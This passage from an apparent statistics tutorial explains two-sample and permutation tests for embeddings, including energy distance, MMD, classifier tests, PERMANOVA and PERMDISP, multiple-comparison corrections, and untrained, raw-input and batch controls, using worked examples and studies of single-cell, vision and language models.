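Energy distance and MMD come from different fields, but Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that energy distance is a form of MMD. Choose any fixed point z₀ and turn the distance into a kernel:

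k(x, y) = ½[d(x, z₀) + d(y, z₀) − d(x, y)].

With this kernel, D = 2·MMD². The kernel's first two terms each depend on only one item, so they cancel when MMD² subtracts the similarities between categories from those within them, leaving only the distances between items.

For the eight items, setting z₀ = 0 makes the kernel the smaller of the two numbers. Its average is 1.0625 within A, 6.4375 within B and 2.1875 between them, so MMD² = 1.0625 + 6.4375 − 2 × 2.1875 = 3.125. This is exactly half the energy distance of 6.25, as expected. Reporting both as if they were independent evidence therefore adds little. Energy distance needs no bandwidth, but MMD with a well-chosen kernel can be more sensitive.

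### The classifier two-sample test

As the first section noted, a classifier can beat chance on new items only if the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test with five steps:

1. Label the items of one category 0 and those of the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set.
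3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the distributions are the same, the number of correct answers on n test items follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of one half. Any classifier can be used, but each detects only the differences it can learn. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier would find the ring that a linear probe mostly misses.

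Accuracy is easier to interpret than an energy distance of 6.25, but the items used for training can't also be used in the test. If eight items are split in half, guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four test items right, so even a perfect score can't reach the 5% level. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small data sets for this reason, and adds that accuracy loses power because it can take only a few distinct values.

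Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a real difference. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 60%, tested at the 5% level, the chance is about 64% with 100 test items and 99% with 400. One of their experiments compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, using 216 test items. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial, while the standard form of MMD detected it in 91% of trials.

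Liu and colleagues show that when MMD uses a kernel built from the classifier's yes-or-no answers, it equals the difference between the classifier's accuracy and one half. This kernel doesn't account for how confident the classifier was, which is one reason the classifier test can miss differences that MMD with other kernels detects.

### PERMANOVA

PERMANOVA, short for permutational multivariate analysis of variance, splits the variation among all items into a part between categories and a part within them. It needs only the distances. For N items in g categories, where category c has n_c items,

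SS_total = (1/N) · (sum of d² over all pairs),

SS_within = Σ_c (1/n_c) · (sum of d² over the pairs in category c),

SS_between = SS_total − SS_within.

The test statistic, called pseudo-F, and the share of variation that the categories account for are

F = [SS_between/(g − 1)] / [SS_within/(N − g)] and R² = SS_between/SS_total.

The 28 squared distances among the eight items add up to 636, so SS_total = 636/8 = 79.5. The squared distances within A add up to 83 and those within B to 35, so SS_within = 83/4 + 35/4 = 29.5. This leaves SS_between = 50. Pseudo-F is therefore 50/(29.5/6) = 10.2, and R² is 50/79.5 = 0.63.

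With Euclidean distances and two categories, SS_between also equals n_A·n_B/N times the squared distance between the category averages, which here is 2 × 5² = 50. PERMANOVA in this case tests whether the averages, or centroids, differ. It would find no difference in the ring example, because the centroids coincide.

Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, proposed the same quantity for comparing two sets of items in a network's last hidden layer. In their experiments on audio, photographs and brain scans, tests of this kind missed fewer real differences than other methods, by up to 35 percentage points. A comparison of centroids can therefore be enough when the network has already arranged the items in a useful way. The main strengths and blind spots of the four methods are:

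| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance, Euclidean | Any difference in distribution | Gives no indication of what differs |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Any difference in distribution | Depends on the bandwidth |
| Classifier test | Whatever the classifier can learn | Needs separate training items |
| PERMANOVA, Euclidean | A difference between centroids | Also reacts to unequal spread |

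PERMANOVA handles any number of categories at once, as does DISCO, its counterpart for energy distance, which *Equivalence Test in Multi-dimensional Space with Applications in A/B Testing* (2018) describes. DISCO splits up the distances themselves, or another power of them, and includes ordinary analysis of variance as a special case. In *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*, Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe a more general method, which pairs each item's embedding with a vector that encodes its category and tests whether the two are statistically independent. They prove that, for two categories, this is equivalent to using energy distance or MMD.

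### From a score to a p-value

Label permutation gives a p-value for any of these scores, and the investigator has to compute the distances only once.

Swapping the names A and B changes none of the scores, so the 70 possible labellings of the eight items give only 35 different splits into two groups of four. The only split that scores higher than the true one is {0, 1, 2, 5} against {6, 7, 8, 9}, with an energy distance of 7.75 and a pseudo-F of 19.1. Counting the true split itself, two of the 35 splits score at least as high as the true one, so p = 2/35 = 0.057. MMD with a bandwidth of 4 gives the same p-value.

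An R² of 0.63 is large, yet the result just misses the 5% level. The data set is so small that even the best split could only reach p = 1/35 = 0.029. The limit was more severe in one permutation test in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), where only six labellings were possible and p could not fall below 1/6. A non-significant result from such a test provides almost no information, so the investigator should work out the lowest possible p-value before running it.

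With more items, the investigator draws random shuffles and calculates p with the formula from the first section. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) keeps the 1 that the formula adds so that p is never zero. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* omits it, so with its default of 500 shuffles it can return p = 0, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify.

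### Significant but trivial differences

A statistically significant difference can be small, as Suresh (2025) shows in *Two-Faced Social Agents*. Suresh gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of 45 fictional students from low, middle or high socioeconomic backgrounds. The model answered 54 mathematics questions as each student, under three sets of test conditions. Suresh then used a separate network to embed the written reasoning behind 6,947 correct answers.

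PERMANOVA found a difference between the three backgrounds (p < 0.001), but background accounted for only 0.13% of the variation among the embeddings (R² = 0.0013). Even with shuffled labels, R² averages (g − 1)/(N − 1) for g groups and N embeddings, which is 0.03% here. The silhouette of the three groups was −0.0025, so they overlapped completely. Someone who saw only the p-value would expect a much stronger influence than this one, which Suresh rightly calls "minute".

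*Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) compared blood-cell measurements from 570 leukaemia patients in three cohorts. PERMANOVA gave p = 0.001 and an R² of 0.61. The p-value is similar to the one for the students' backgrounds, but the cohorts accounted for almost 500 times as much of the variation. An investigator should therefore always report an effect size, such as R² or classifier accuracy, and compare it with its average under shuffled labels.

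The two studies also differ in what counts as one item. Legrand and colleagues had measurements of 1,000 cells per patient, but they summarised each patient's cells before testing for differences between patients. Testing 570,000 cells as if they were independent would have made almost any difference significant. Suresh's 6,947 answers came from only 45 students, and all of a student's answers share the same background, so shuffling backgrounds among students would be a better test than shuffling them among answers.

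An earlier run with GPT-5 shows a different problem with free shuffling. Fifteen fictional students answered the same 28 questions under the three conditions, and the test gave p = 1.000 with an R² of 0.0004. Shuffled labels should give an average R² of about 0.0016, so the true groups were more alike than random ones. This is probably because each background group answered the same questions, while random groups get slightly different mixtures of questions. Suresh interprets the result as a complete collapse of the differences between students, but variation between questions could have hidden a small difference.

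### Why testing the distances directly is wrong

Neither a t-test nor a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is suitable for comparing all the distances within categories with all the distances between them. A t-test compares averages, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Both assume that the values are independent, which distances are not.

In the eight-item example, the 12 distances within categories average 2.67, and the 16 between categories average 5.125. A standard t-test gives t = 2.87 and p = 0.008, which overstates the evidence. The permutation test on the same data gave p = 0.057, because two of the 35 possible splits produce a gap at least that large.

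The 28 distances come from eight items, and each item contributes to seven of them. If the A item at 6 had been at 3, seven distances would have changed together, but the t-test treats them as seven independent observations. The number of distances grows faster than the number of items, so the problem is worse in larger data sets, where 100 items produce 4,950 distances. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the same flaw, even though it would not reach significance here.

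The average gap between the two lists is still a good score, but the shortcut calculates its p-value incorrectly. The investigator should instead shuffle the items' labels, sort the distances again into "within" and "between", and recompute the gap. Shuffling the distances themselves would repeat the error, because it would break the links between distances that share an item.

### Unequal spread

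PERMANOVA can also give a small p-value when two categories have the same centroid but one is more spread out. This happens when the categories differ in size. Suppose category A has n_A items with variance σ_A² and category B has n_B items with variance σ_B². The difference between their sample averages has variance

σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B.

Shuffling mixes the items, so it treats both categories as having the same variance, the average over all items. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, A has eight items and B has 43, and A's variance is four times B's. In units of B's variance, the difference between the two categories' averages has a true variance of 4/8 + 1/43 = 0.52, but its variance across shuffles is only about 0.22. A test at the 5% level therefore comes out significant about 21% of the time even though the true centroids are the same.

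If the larger category is more spread out, the error goes the other way. The same test is then significant only about 0.2% of the time, so a real difference between centroids could go unnoticed. With equal category sizes, the two variances match and the error nearly disappears. Embeddings with many coordinates make the problem worse, because the discrepancies in the coordinates add up.

A significant result in the first case is correct for a two-sample test, since the distributions do differ, but it is not evidence that the categories are in different places.

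PERMDISP, a companion test, helps to tell the two apart. It measures each item's distance to the centroid of its own category, then tests whether the average distance differs between categories, again by permutation. In the eight-item example, the average distance is 1.875 for A and 1.25 for B. F is only 0.51, so there is no sign of unequal spread, but with four items per category the test could detect only a very large difference.

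If PERMANOVA is significant and PERMDISP is not, the categories more likely differ in their centroids than in their spread. If both are significant, the categories may differ in position, in spread or in both. The investigator can then repeat PERMANOVA on random subsets with equal numbers of items from each category.

### Depression symptoms in a language model

*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) combines PERMANOVA with PERMDISP to find where a language model separates kinds of symptoms. The study used 51 descriptions of depression symptoms from six sources, including diagnostic manuals and questionnaires. Psychiatrists sorted these into 19 about mood, 24 about the body (such as sleep and appetite) and eight about suicidality. The model was the version of Gemma-3-27B trained only to predict text. Its training did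 not use these three groups as labels, though its training text very probably described the same symptoms.

In a pilot with the original wording, the descriptions from one source, PROCEED, separated from all the others regardless of clinical content. PROCEED lists symptoms as bullet points, and the model's embeddings reflected that format. Zhu and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude Opus 4, rewrite every description in third-person prose, and then checked its output themselves.

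They ran the new texts through Gemma and recorded the hidden states of every token at 63 points, the input embeddings and the output of each of the 62 layers that follow. They left out the first token because of its extreme values. To measure how far apart two descriptions were, they used four distances:

- the cosine distance between the average hidden states
- the Euclidean distance between the average hidden states
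- the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of token states into the other
- the energy distance between the two sets of token states

Energy distance here compares two texts, not two categories. Each distance came in two versions, one with the original hidden states and one with every state scaled to unit length. For each of the eight variants, Zhu and colleagues ran PERMANOVA and PERMDISP at all 63 layers with 9,999 shuffles. They discarded layers where PERMDISP was significant at the 5% level and picked the remaining layer with the highest pseudo-F:

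| Distance | Hidden states | Best layer | Pseudo-F | PERMANOVA p | PERMDISP p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | original | 36 | 6.35 | <0.0001 | 0.069 |
| Cosine | unit length | 40 | 6.37 | <0.0001 | 0.083 |
| Euclidean | original | 21 | 6.91 | 0.0002 | 0.431 |
| Euclidean | unit length | 35 | 3.66 | 0.0005 | 0.110 |
| Earth mover's | original | 21 | 2.83 | <0.0001 | 0.471 |
| Earth mover's | unit length | 35 | 2.47 | 0.0016 | 0.193 |
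| Energy | original | 21 | 6.49 | 0.0010 | 0.649 |
| Energy | unit length | 35 | 5.77 | <0.0001 | 0.057 |

The study used layer 21 for the remaining analyses because it had the highest pseudo-F and three variants led to the same choice. The effect there is not trivial, since a pseudo-F of 6.91 with 51 items in three groups corresponds to an R² of 0.22, while shuffled labels would average 0.04.

The agreement between the three variants is weaker support than it seems, since all three use the same texts and unscaled hidden states. The other five variants chose layers between 35 and 40. Comparing pseudo-F values across distances is also risky. Zhu and colleagues argue that the values are comparable because pseudo-F is a ratio and doesn't depend on scale, but in their own results, a pseudo-F of 2.83 for the earth mover's distance was rarer under shuffled labels than a pseudo-F of 6.49 for the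 energy distance.

The PERMDISP results at layer 21 are far from significant, but this is weak evidence that the groups are equally spread out. With only eight descriptions of suicidality, their average distance to their centroid is uncertain. It would have to differ from the average for the 24 descriptions of bodily symptoms by about 0.8 standard deviations to reach the 5% level. A smaller difference could easily go undetected and still affect PERMANOVA, since the groups are unequal in size. An equivalence test would be more informative because it tests whether the difference in spread is smaller than a stated limit. Comparing random sets of eight descriptions from each group would also help.

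Format may still have contributed after the rewriting. In the published texts, 11 of the 24 descriptions of bodily symptoms begin with "The person", and all 11 come from one questionnaire, the Hamilton scale. None of the 19 mood descriptions begin that way, and most begin with "They". The texts also vary in length from one short sentence to a long paragraph. These differences are small, but they could affect the embeddings because many of the texts are short and every token contributes to the average. Shuffling labels only within each questionnaire would help check for this. In Holmström and colleagues' analysis of 21 language models, the p-value for an association rose from 0.0001 to 0.405 when they shuffled only within model families instead of freely.

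Zhu and colleagues tested layer 21 on passages that had not been used to select it. They averaged the hidden states for each of three symptom groups to get one direction per group, then scored how strongly 423 other passages aligned with each direction. On every direction, passages about the corresponding symptom had the highest median score. But the typical mood passage scored −0.08 for mood and 0.85 for suicidality, so the scores can rank passages on one symptom but not identify a passage's main symptom. All the mood passages came from two books, while 106 of the 141 suicidality passages came from Reddit, so differences between books and Reddit posts could account for part of the ranking.

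### Correcting for the choice of layer

Testing eight distances at each of 63 layers makes 504 tests, so the risk of a false match is even greater than with the 20 taxonomies considered earlier. If the tests at the 63 layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 96%. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the actual chance is lower, but no simple formula gives it.

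The remedy is the same as for clustering settings chosen with the labels, which is to repeat the search for every shuffle. For layers, this gives the maximum-statistic permutation test:

1. Compute the score at every layer with the true labels and note the highest.
2. Shuffle the labels once and use this same shuffle at every layer.
3. Note the highest score that the shuffled labels reach at any layer.
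4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and calculate the p-value from these maxima.

Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. If the search also covers several distance measures, the investigator should first convert each score to a p-value, since a given pseudo-F is more unusual for some measures than for others, and then use the smallest p-value instead of the highest score.

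A filter such as the PERMDISP rule is part of the search, so in principle it has to be rerun for every shuffle, which would be slow because PERMDISP needs shuffles of its own. A simpler option is to skip the filter on the shuffled data and compare the chosen layer's score with each shuffle's highest score across all layers. This makes the test stricter than necessary but still valid.

Zhu and colleagues did not apply such a correction. A rough substitute is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. For Euclidean distance at layer 21, this gives 0.0002 × 63 = 0.013 for the search over layers, and 0.10 for all 504 tests. The second figure is certainly too pessimistic, because the tests overlap so much. The difference between the symptom groups would therefore probably remain significant after a proper correction, at least as a difference between these texts.

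It is much less certain that the groups differ most at layer 21. Even a corrected p-value would only show that they differ somewhere in the network, not that they differ more at layer 21 than at layer 20 or 35. The investigator could examine this by drawing many random subsets of the descriptions and counting how often each layer shows the largest difference.

A bandwidth or kernel selected on the test data must also be selected again for every shuffle. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the kernel on one half of the data and running the test on the other half. This is simple and valid, but it would have left Zhu and colleagues with four descriptions of suicidality in each half. Some tests have the selection built in. MGC, one of those that Panda and colleagues compare, tries many neighbourhood sizes, keeps the best result, and repeats the whole procedure for every shuffle.

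### Correcting for many pairs of categories

A significant result for three or more categories doesn't show which of them differ. In the study by Legrand and colleagues, two of the three cohorts overlapped almost completely in a plot, and the high R² came mainly from the third. Investigators usually then test the categories in pairs, but ten categories make 45 pairs. At the 5% level, about two of these would appear to differ even if none did.

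The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the results before it as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It finds the largest rank r at which the r-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05·r/m, and counts the first r results as significant. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, under certain conditions on how the tests depend on each other.

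For example, suppose three pairs have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. Under Holm, the first is significant because 0.01 is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, but the procedure stops at the second because 0.03 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all three are significant because the largest, 0.04, is below 0.05.

The choice of correction can substantially change how many differences are significant. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared language models with people on 195 combinations of a language and a pair of model families. The difference was positive and significant in 161 of them after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but in only 122 after Holm. Holm is better if a claim about a specific pair of categories matters. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first survey of many pairs, where a few false positives do little harm.

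Small categories can make either correction impossible to pass. Seven categories of five items, roughly the size of the columns in the Atom2Vec study, make 21 pairs. The ten items in each pair can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so the lowest possible p-value for a pair is 0.008. Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/21 = 0.0024, so no pair could be significant, however far apart the categories were. The investigator should then test all the categories together and report the distances between pairs without p-values.

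## Ruling out explanations other than learning

Label permutation can show that embeddings and categories are related, but not that training produced the relationship. Plate objected that Elman's word classes might have appeared even in a network that had learned nothing. Shuffling the class labels would not have answered this objection, because words of the same class occur in similar contexts whether or not the network learns.

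An untrained control tests whether the grouping depends on training. The investigator runs the same items through the same architecture with random weights and scores the result in the same way. A raw-input control skips the network and clusters the inputs themselves, or a simple reduction of them such as their principal components. A nuisance control checks whether the embeddings instead group items by another variable that is correlated with the category, such as the laboratory that supplied each item.

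| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Result that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs produce the grouping without any training | The trained network scores clearly higher |
| Raw input or principal components | The grouping was already just as clear in the data | The embeddings score clearly higher than the input |
| Nuisance variable | The embeddings follow a variable that is correlated with the category | The relation holds among items with the same value of that variable |

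The comparison is fair only if the controls get the same treatment as the trained network. If the investigator reports the best of 30 layers for the trained network, the untrained network's score should also be the best of its 30 layers. An untrained network's score varies with its random weights, so one untrained network is not enough. If the trained network scores higher than all m untrained ones, a rank-based test gives p = 1/(m + 1). With ten untrained networks, the lowest possible p is about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes 19.

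### How much an untrained network preserves

Random weights don't scramble the inputs as thoroughly as one might expect. Take a very wide layer whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0, followed by the common ReLU step, which replaces negative values with 0. If two inputs have a cosine similarity of ρ, their outputs have a similarity of approximately

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)·ρ] / π.

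Suppose that inputs from the same category have a similarity of 0.8 and inputs from different categories 0.2. Applying the formula repeatedly gives:

| Untrained layers | Same category | Different categories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw input) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Each layer pushes all the similarities towards 1 but keeps them in the same order. After ten layers, an item's nearest neighbours are still the ones it had in the raw input, so a neighbour score would be just as high. Real layers have a limited width, which adds a random error to every similarity. As the differences between similarities shrink, these errors hide more of the structure.

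An untrained network doesn't group items given as one-hot inputs, because all pairs start out equally similar and stay that way. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one matters most for images, texts and cells, where items of the same category often resemble each other before any network has processed them.

The same problem affects other ways of looking inside networks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break hidden states down into many simple features. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that these features looked about as clean in untrained transformers as in trained ones.

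### Withheld cell types

Single-cell biology provides a good example of these controls. Biologists use sequencing to measure how active each gene is in each cell, then sort the cells into types based on those measurements. Several groups have trained large networks on millions of cells without type labels, hoping the embeddings would group new cells by type. Biologists also have simple methods for doing this, which can serve as controls.

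*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these networks, Geneformer and scGPT. Both are transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of a cell's gene activity. Geneformer takes as input a list of the cell's genes, ordered by relative activity, and was trained on 27.4 million cells. scGPT takes each gene together with its activity, sorted into 50 levels, and its largest version was trained on 33 million cells. The researchers extracted one embedding per cell for five data sets, without training either network further.

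The raw-input control was the activity of the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells. Choosing these genes requires no network or labels. Overall, their activity matched the cell types better than either network's embeddings did on every measure the researchers used, so the result doesn't depend on the silhouette, which is a weak basis for comparing embeddings. scGPT did better than this control on one data set, which contained about 12,000 blood cells.

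Two established methods, Harmony and scVI, also did better than Geneformer and scGPT on most of the data sets. They are a less direct control because the researchers fitted them to each data set but did not adjust the two networks. Kedzierska and colleagues argue that this comparison is realistic because a laboratory can easily fit such a method to its own cells.

Overlap between the training and test data can't explain the networks' weak results, because it would have improved them. scGPT's training data included two of the five test data sets, and Geneformer's partly overlapped with a third. Neither network consistently beat Harmony and scVI on the cells it had been trained on.

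The study also compared an untrained control, a version of scGPT with random weights, with three trained versions: one trained on 814,000 kidney cells, one on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and one on the full 33 million cells. All three had a higher median score across the data sets than the control, and the improvement was clear on the data set of 12,000 blood cells. But on some data sets, the kidney version did no better than the control. The blood and bone marrow version slightly outperformed the one trained on all 33 million cells, even on other tissues, so more training data did not always help.

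Training therefore made scGPT's embeddings match the cell types better, but usually not as well as the 2,000 genes did. The architecture probably loses some of the genes' information about cell type, and training recovers part of it. A researcher who ran only the untrained control might have concluded that scGPT had discovered the cell types, and one who ran only the raw-input control might have concluded that its training had achieved nothing.

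Kedzierska and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned their training task, which is useful whenever embeddings do worse than the input. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted gene activity less accurately than a baseline that always predicts the average. Adding the embedding improved its predictions only slightly. Geneformer's predicted rankings of genes had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true rankings. So the networks may have grouped cells poorly partly because they hadn't fully learned the training task, and not only because that task has little to do with cell types.

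### Batch as a rival explanation

Batch effects, such as differences between sequencing methods, can make embeddings group cells by batch instead of by type. One of the five data sets combined pancreas cells from five sources. In plots of Geneformer's embeddings, the cells grouped mainly by batch and the types were mixed together. scGPT's embeddings separated the types somewhat, but the cells still grouped mainly by batch.

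These UMAP plots are poor evidence by themselves, but a measurement supports them for Geneformer. In every data set, batch accounted for a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original gene data, so the network had made the technical differences more prominent.

The 2,000 genes scored best for mixing batches in all five data sets, although nobody had corrected them for batch. Kedzierska and colleagues point out that they computed these scores in all 2,000 dimensions, while the plots show only two. Noise in so many coordinates may have made the batches look better mixed than they were.

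A larger benchmark, *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It scored embeddings on how well they removed batch differences while preserving biological ones. Averaged over the data sets, only Harmony and ResPAN, both designed for batch correction, scored higher than the uncorrected data. scGPT beat Harmony on just two of 11 data sets. But its performance fell notably without pretraining, so here too the training contributed something, even though the uncorrected data scored higher on average.

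### Thirteen models against principal components

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive raw-input control in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*. They compared 13 single-cell models with a standard reduction of the input, the first 50 principal components of the 2,000 most variable genes. They tested cell-type clustering on 13 data sets. To limit leakage, they included six published after October 2025, when all the models had already been trained or published. The other seven came from a public collection that some of the models may have used in training.

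One data set contained stomach cells of 20 types in four batches. The agreement between clusters and cell types was:

| Representation | ARI |
|---|---|
| SCimilarity | 0.68 |
| 50 principal components | 0.65 |
| Strongest of the other models | about 0.57 |

Over all the data sets and measures, principal components ranked second, behind SCimilarity. Three of the models even had negative silhouettes.

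SCimilarity is a simpler network than large transformers like scGPT, and it was trained on a great deal of data. Its developers used cell-type labels in training, so its lead does not show that a network can find cell types it was never given. The stomach result is better evidence about the input's contribution, because a method not trained on any other cells reached 96% of the best model's ARI.

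The models had a clearer advantage when a few labels were available. Hou and colleagues picked five cell types at random, labelled one cell of each, and assigned every other cell to the type with the nearest labelled example. They repeated this 20 times on each of the six new data sets. Using gene activity directly gave an average accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Most models did much better than 0.54 on a set of liver cells, the example the researchers describe.

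With five labelled cells per type, accuracy using the gene data rose to 0.88. On the liver cells, the gene data did about as well as the best models. This makes sense if the embeddings help mainly by removing noise, because a single cell is a noisy example of its type and averaging five cells removes much of the same noise. Across the few-label tests, UCE, SCimilarity, scFoundation, scGPT and LangCell consistently beat the gene data, while four other models did substantially worse than it.

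The baseline in this test was weaker than the one for clustering. Hou and colleagues considered principal components inapplicable because there were so few labelled cells. But principal components don't require labels, so the researchers could have computed them from all the cells, as they did for clustering. The models' advantage over that baseline might have been smaller.

Labels also helped the models tell apart regions such as tumour and normal tissue in samples from kidney and lung cancers. With five labelled examples per region, most models outperformed the gene data. Without labels, no model had outperformed principal components on data of this kind, which record where in the tissue each measurement came from. In brain tissue, for example, principal components had an ARI of 0.19 and the next-best method 0.18. These low scores suggest that neither the models nor principal components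 recovered the regions well.

When the researchers trained the models further on many labelled cells, most models reached an accuracy of at least 98%. A classifier built on principal components was about as accurate. The advantage of the embeddings was therefore largest when labels were scarce.

### Untrained networks and photographs

Photographs are harder to group by category from the raw input alone, because two pictures of dogs may have few pixels in common. Training should therefore make more of a difference, and comparisons with untrained networks suggest that it does.

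Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used THINGS, a collection of object photographs that people have sorted into broad categories such as animal, tool and vehicle. They kept 1,283 objects in 20 categories. They clustered each network's embeddings with Ward linkage and compared the clusters with the categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), normalized by the larger of the cluster and category entropies instead of their average. For the untrained control, they used three architectures with ten sets of random weights each.

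Networks trained without labels to recognise altered versions of the same photograph had clearly higher AMIs than the untrained networks, and scored about as high as networks trained on category labels. MAE scored low, which is consistent with its grouping of Clevr-4 images by colour instead of shape. Training therefore doesn't guarantee a match with object categories, which also depends on the training task.

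In a second test from the same study, an algorithm matched each object in a network's embeddings to an object in a map of human similarity judgements, using only the distances between objects within each. The researchers counted how often the matched object belonged to the right category, which would happen about 15% of the time by chance. The best matches for the networks trained to recognise altered photographs reached about 25%, above the untrained networks, while MAE stayed at chance.

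These were the best of 500 attempts, which Takahashi and colleagues selected using the correct categories. They selected the same way when estimating the chance level, so the comparison is fair. But when the algorithm selected its best attempt without the categories, all the networks trained without labels or captions fell to chance. The clustering result is the stronger evidence that these networks reflect the categories.

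In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran untrained and raw-input controls on a larger scale, with 162 vision models and 22,248 THINGS photographs. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of photographs and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for food. Their universality score measures how consistently a dimension reappears in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

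Individual dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, and the median for the full set of models was 0.22. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, which is roughly the highest score to expect. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near 0. The dimensions that trained models share therefore don't come from the pixels or the architecture alone.

Universality measures how much networks share a dimension, not how well they group objects by category, so it can't show that untrained networks contain no trace of the categories. An untrained network might group some objects correctly but in a way that no trained network shares. In a separate analysis, what the trained networks shared was largely related to object type. About 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between types of object, compared with about 29% in the least universal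 tenth.

How much structure exists without training depends heavily on the inputs. Simple reductions of the input scored nearly as well as the best trained network for the logical formulas in Pal and Kadıoğlu's study and for the stomach cells, whereas the controls for the photographs scored almost nothing. The measures are not interchangeable, but the difference between the photographs and the other two cases is too large for the choice of measure alone to explain.

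A stricter control is a network trained on unrelated data, which can separate the effects of training in general from what the network learned about the items being tested. Mahner and colleagues compared four models that differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. The kidney version of scGPT is a similar control for blood cells, although it was also trained on far fewer cells than the other versions.

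### Shuffling labels within batches

Untrained and raw-input controls don't rule out a nuisance variable, because the trained network may have learned that variable instead of the category. The usual remedy is to divide the items into blocks, such as batches, and shuffle the category labels only in ways that preserve the relation between block and category.

A small example shows how this works. Twelve items with one-dimensional embeddings come from two batches, and most A items happen to be in batch 1:

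| Batch | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 20, 21, 23, 24, 25 |

The average is 5.8 for category A and 19.2 for category B, a gap of 13.3. There are 924 ways to label six of the 12 items A, and 44 of them produce a gap at least this large. Free shuffling therefore gives p = 44/924 = 0.048, which seems to show that the embeddings reflect the category.

The embeddings reflect the batch. Within batch 1, the B item is slightly below the average of the A items, and within batch 2, the A item is slightly below the average of the B items. Shuffling only within batches keeps one B item in batch 1 and one A item in batch 2, which allows 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements. Of these, 21 have a gap at least as large as the true one, so p = 21/36 = 0.58. PERMANOVA gives the same two p-values, because with two categories of equal size its score increases with the gap.

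Clustering is misleading in the same way. K-means with two clusters recovers the batches exactly, and its ARI with the categories is 0.39. Shuffling within batches never changes this score, because each batch keeps the same number of A and B items, so the whole score is due to batch. Scoring the clusters against the batches as well would have shown this immediately, because that ARI is 1.

In *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) measured how often free shuffling gives false positives. They took 250 samples of gut bacteria from a study that had sampled the same people repeatedly, so each person was a block. They assigned made-up categories with no real effect and ran PERMANOVA, 500 times for each setting. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of these runs.

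The right way to shuffle depends on whether the category can vary within a block. Diet can change from one sample to the next, so the investigator shuffles its labels among each person's own samples. The way someone was born can't change, so all of a person's samples must keep the same label, and the investigator shuffles labels among whole people. The false-positive rates were:

| Category | Free shuffling | Restricted shuffling |
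|---|---|---|
| Varies within a person | 30.4% | 4.2% (within people) |
| Fixed for each person | 73.8% | 5.4% (among people) |

Suresh's 45 fictional students are an example of the fixed case, because each student has only one background. In single-cell data, cell type varies within a donor, but disease status does not. A test for a difference between healthy and diseased donors therefore has only as many independent items as there are donors, however many cells each donor contributed.

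Adding the block to the statistical model is not a reliable substitute for restricting the shuffles. When Manage and colleagues entered the category first and the person second, PERMANOVA gave a false positive in nearly every run. The standard software assigns variation to the variables in the order they appear, so it attributes any variation shared by the category and the person to the category.

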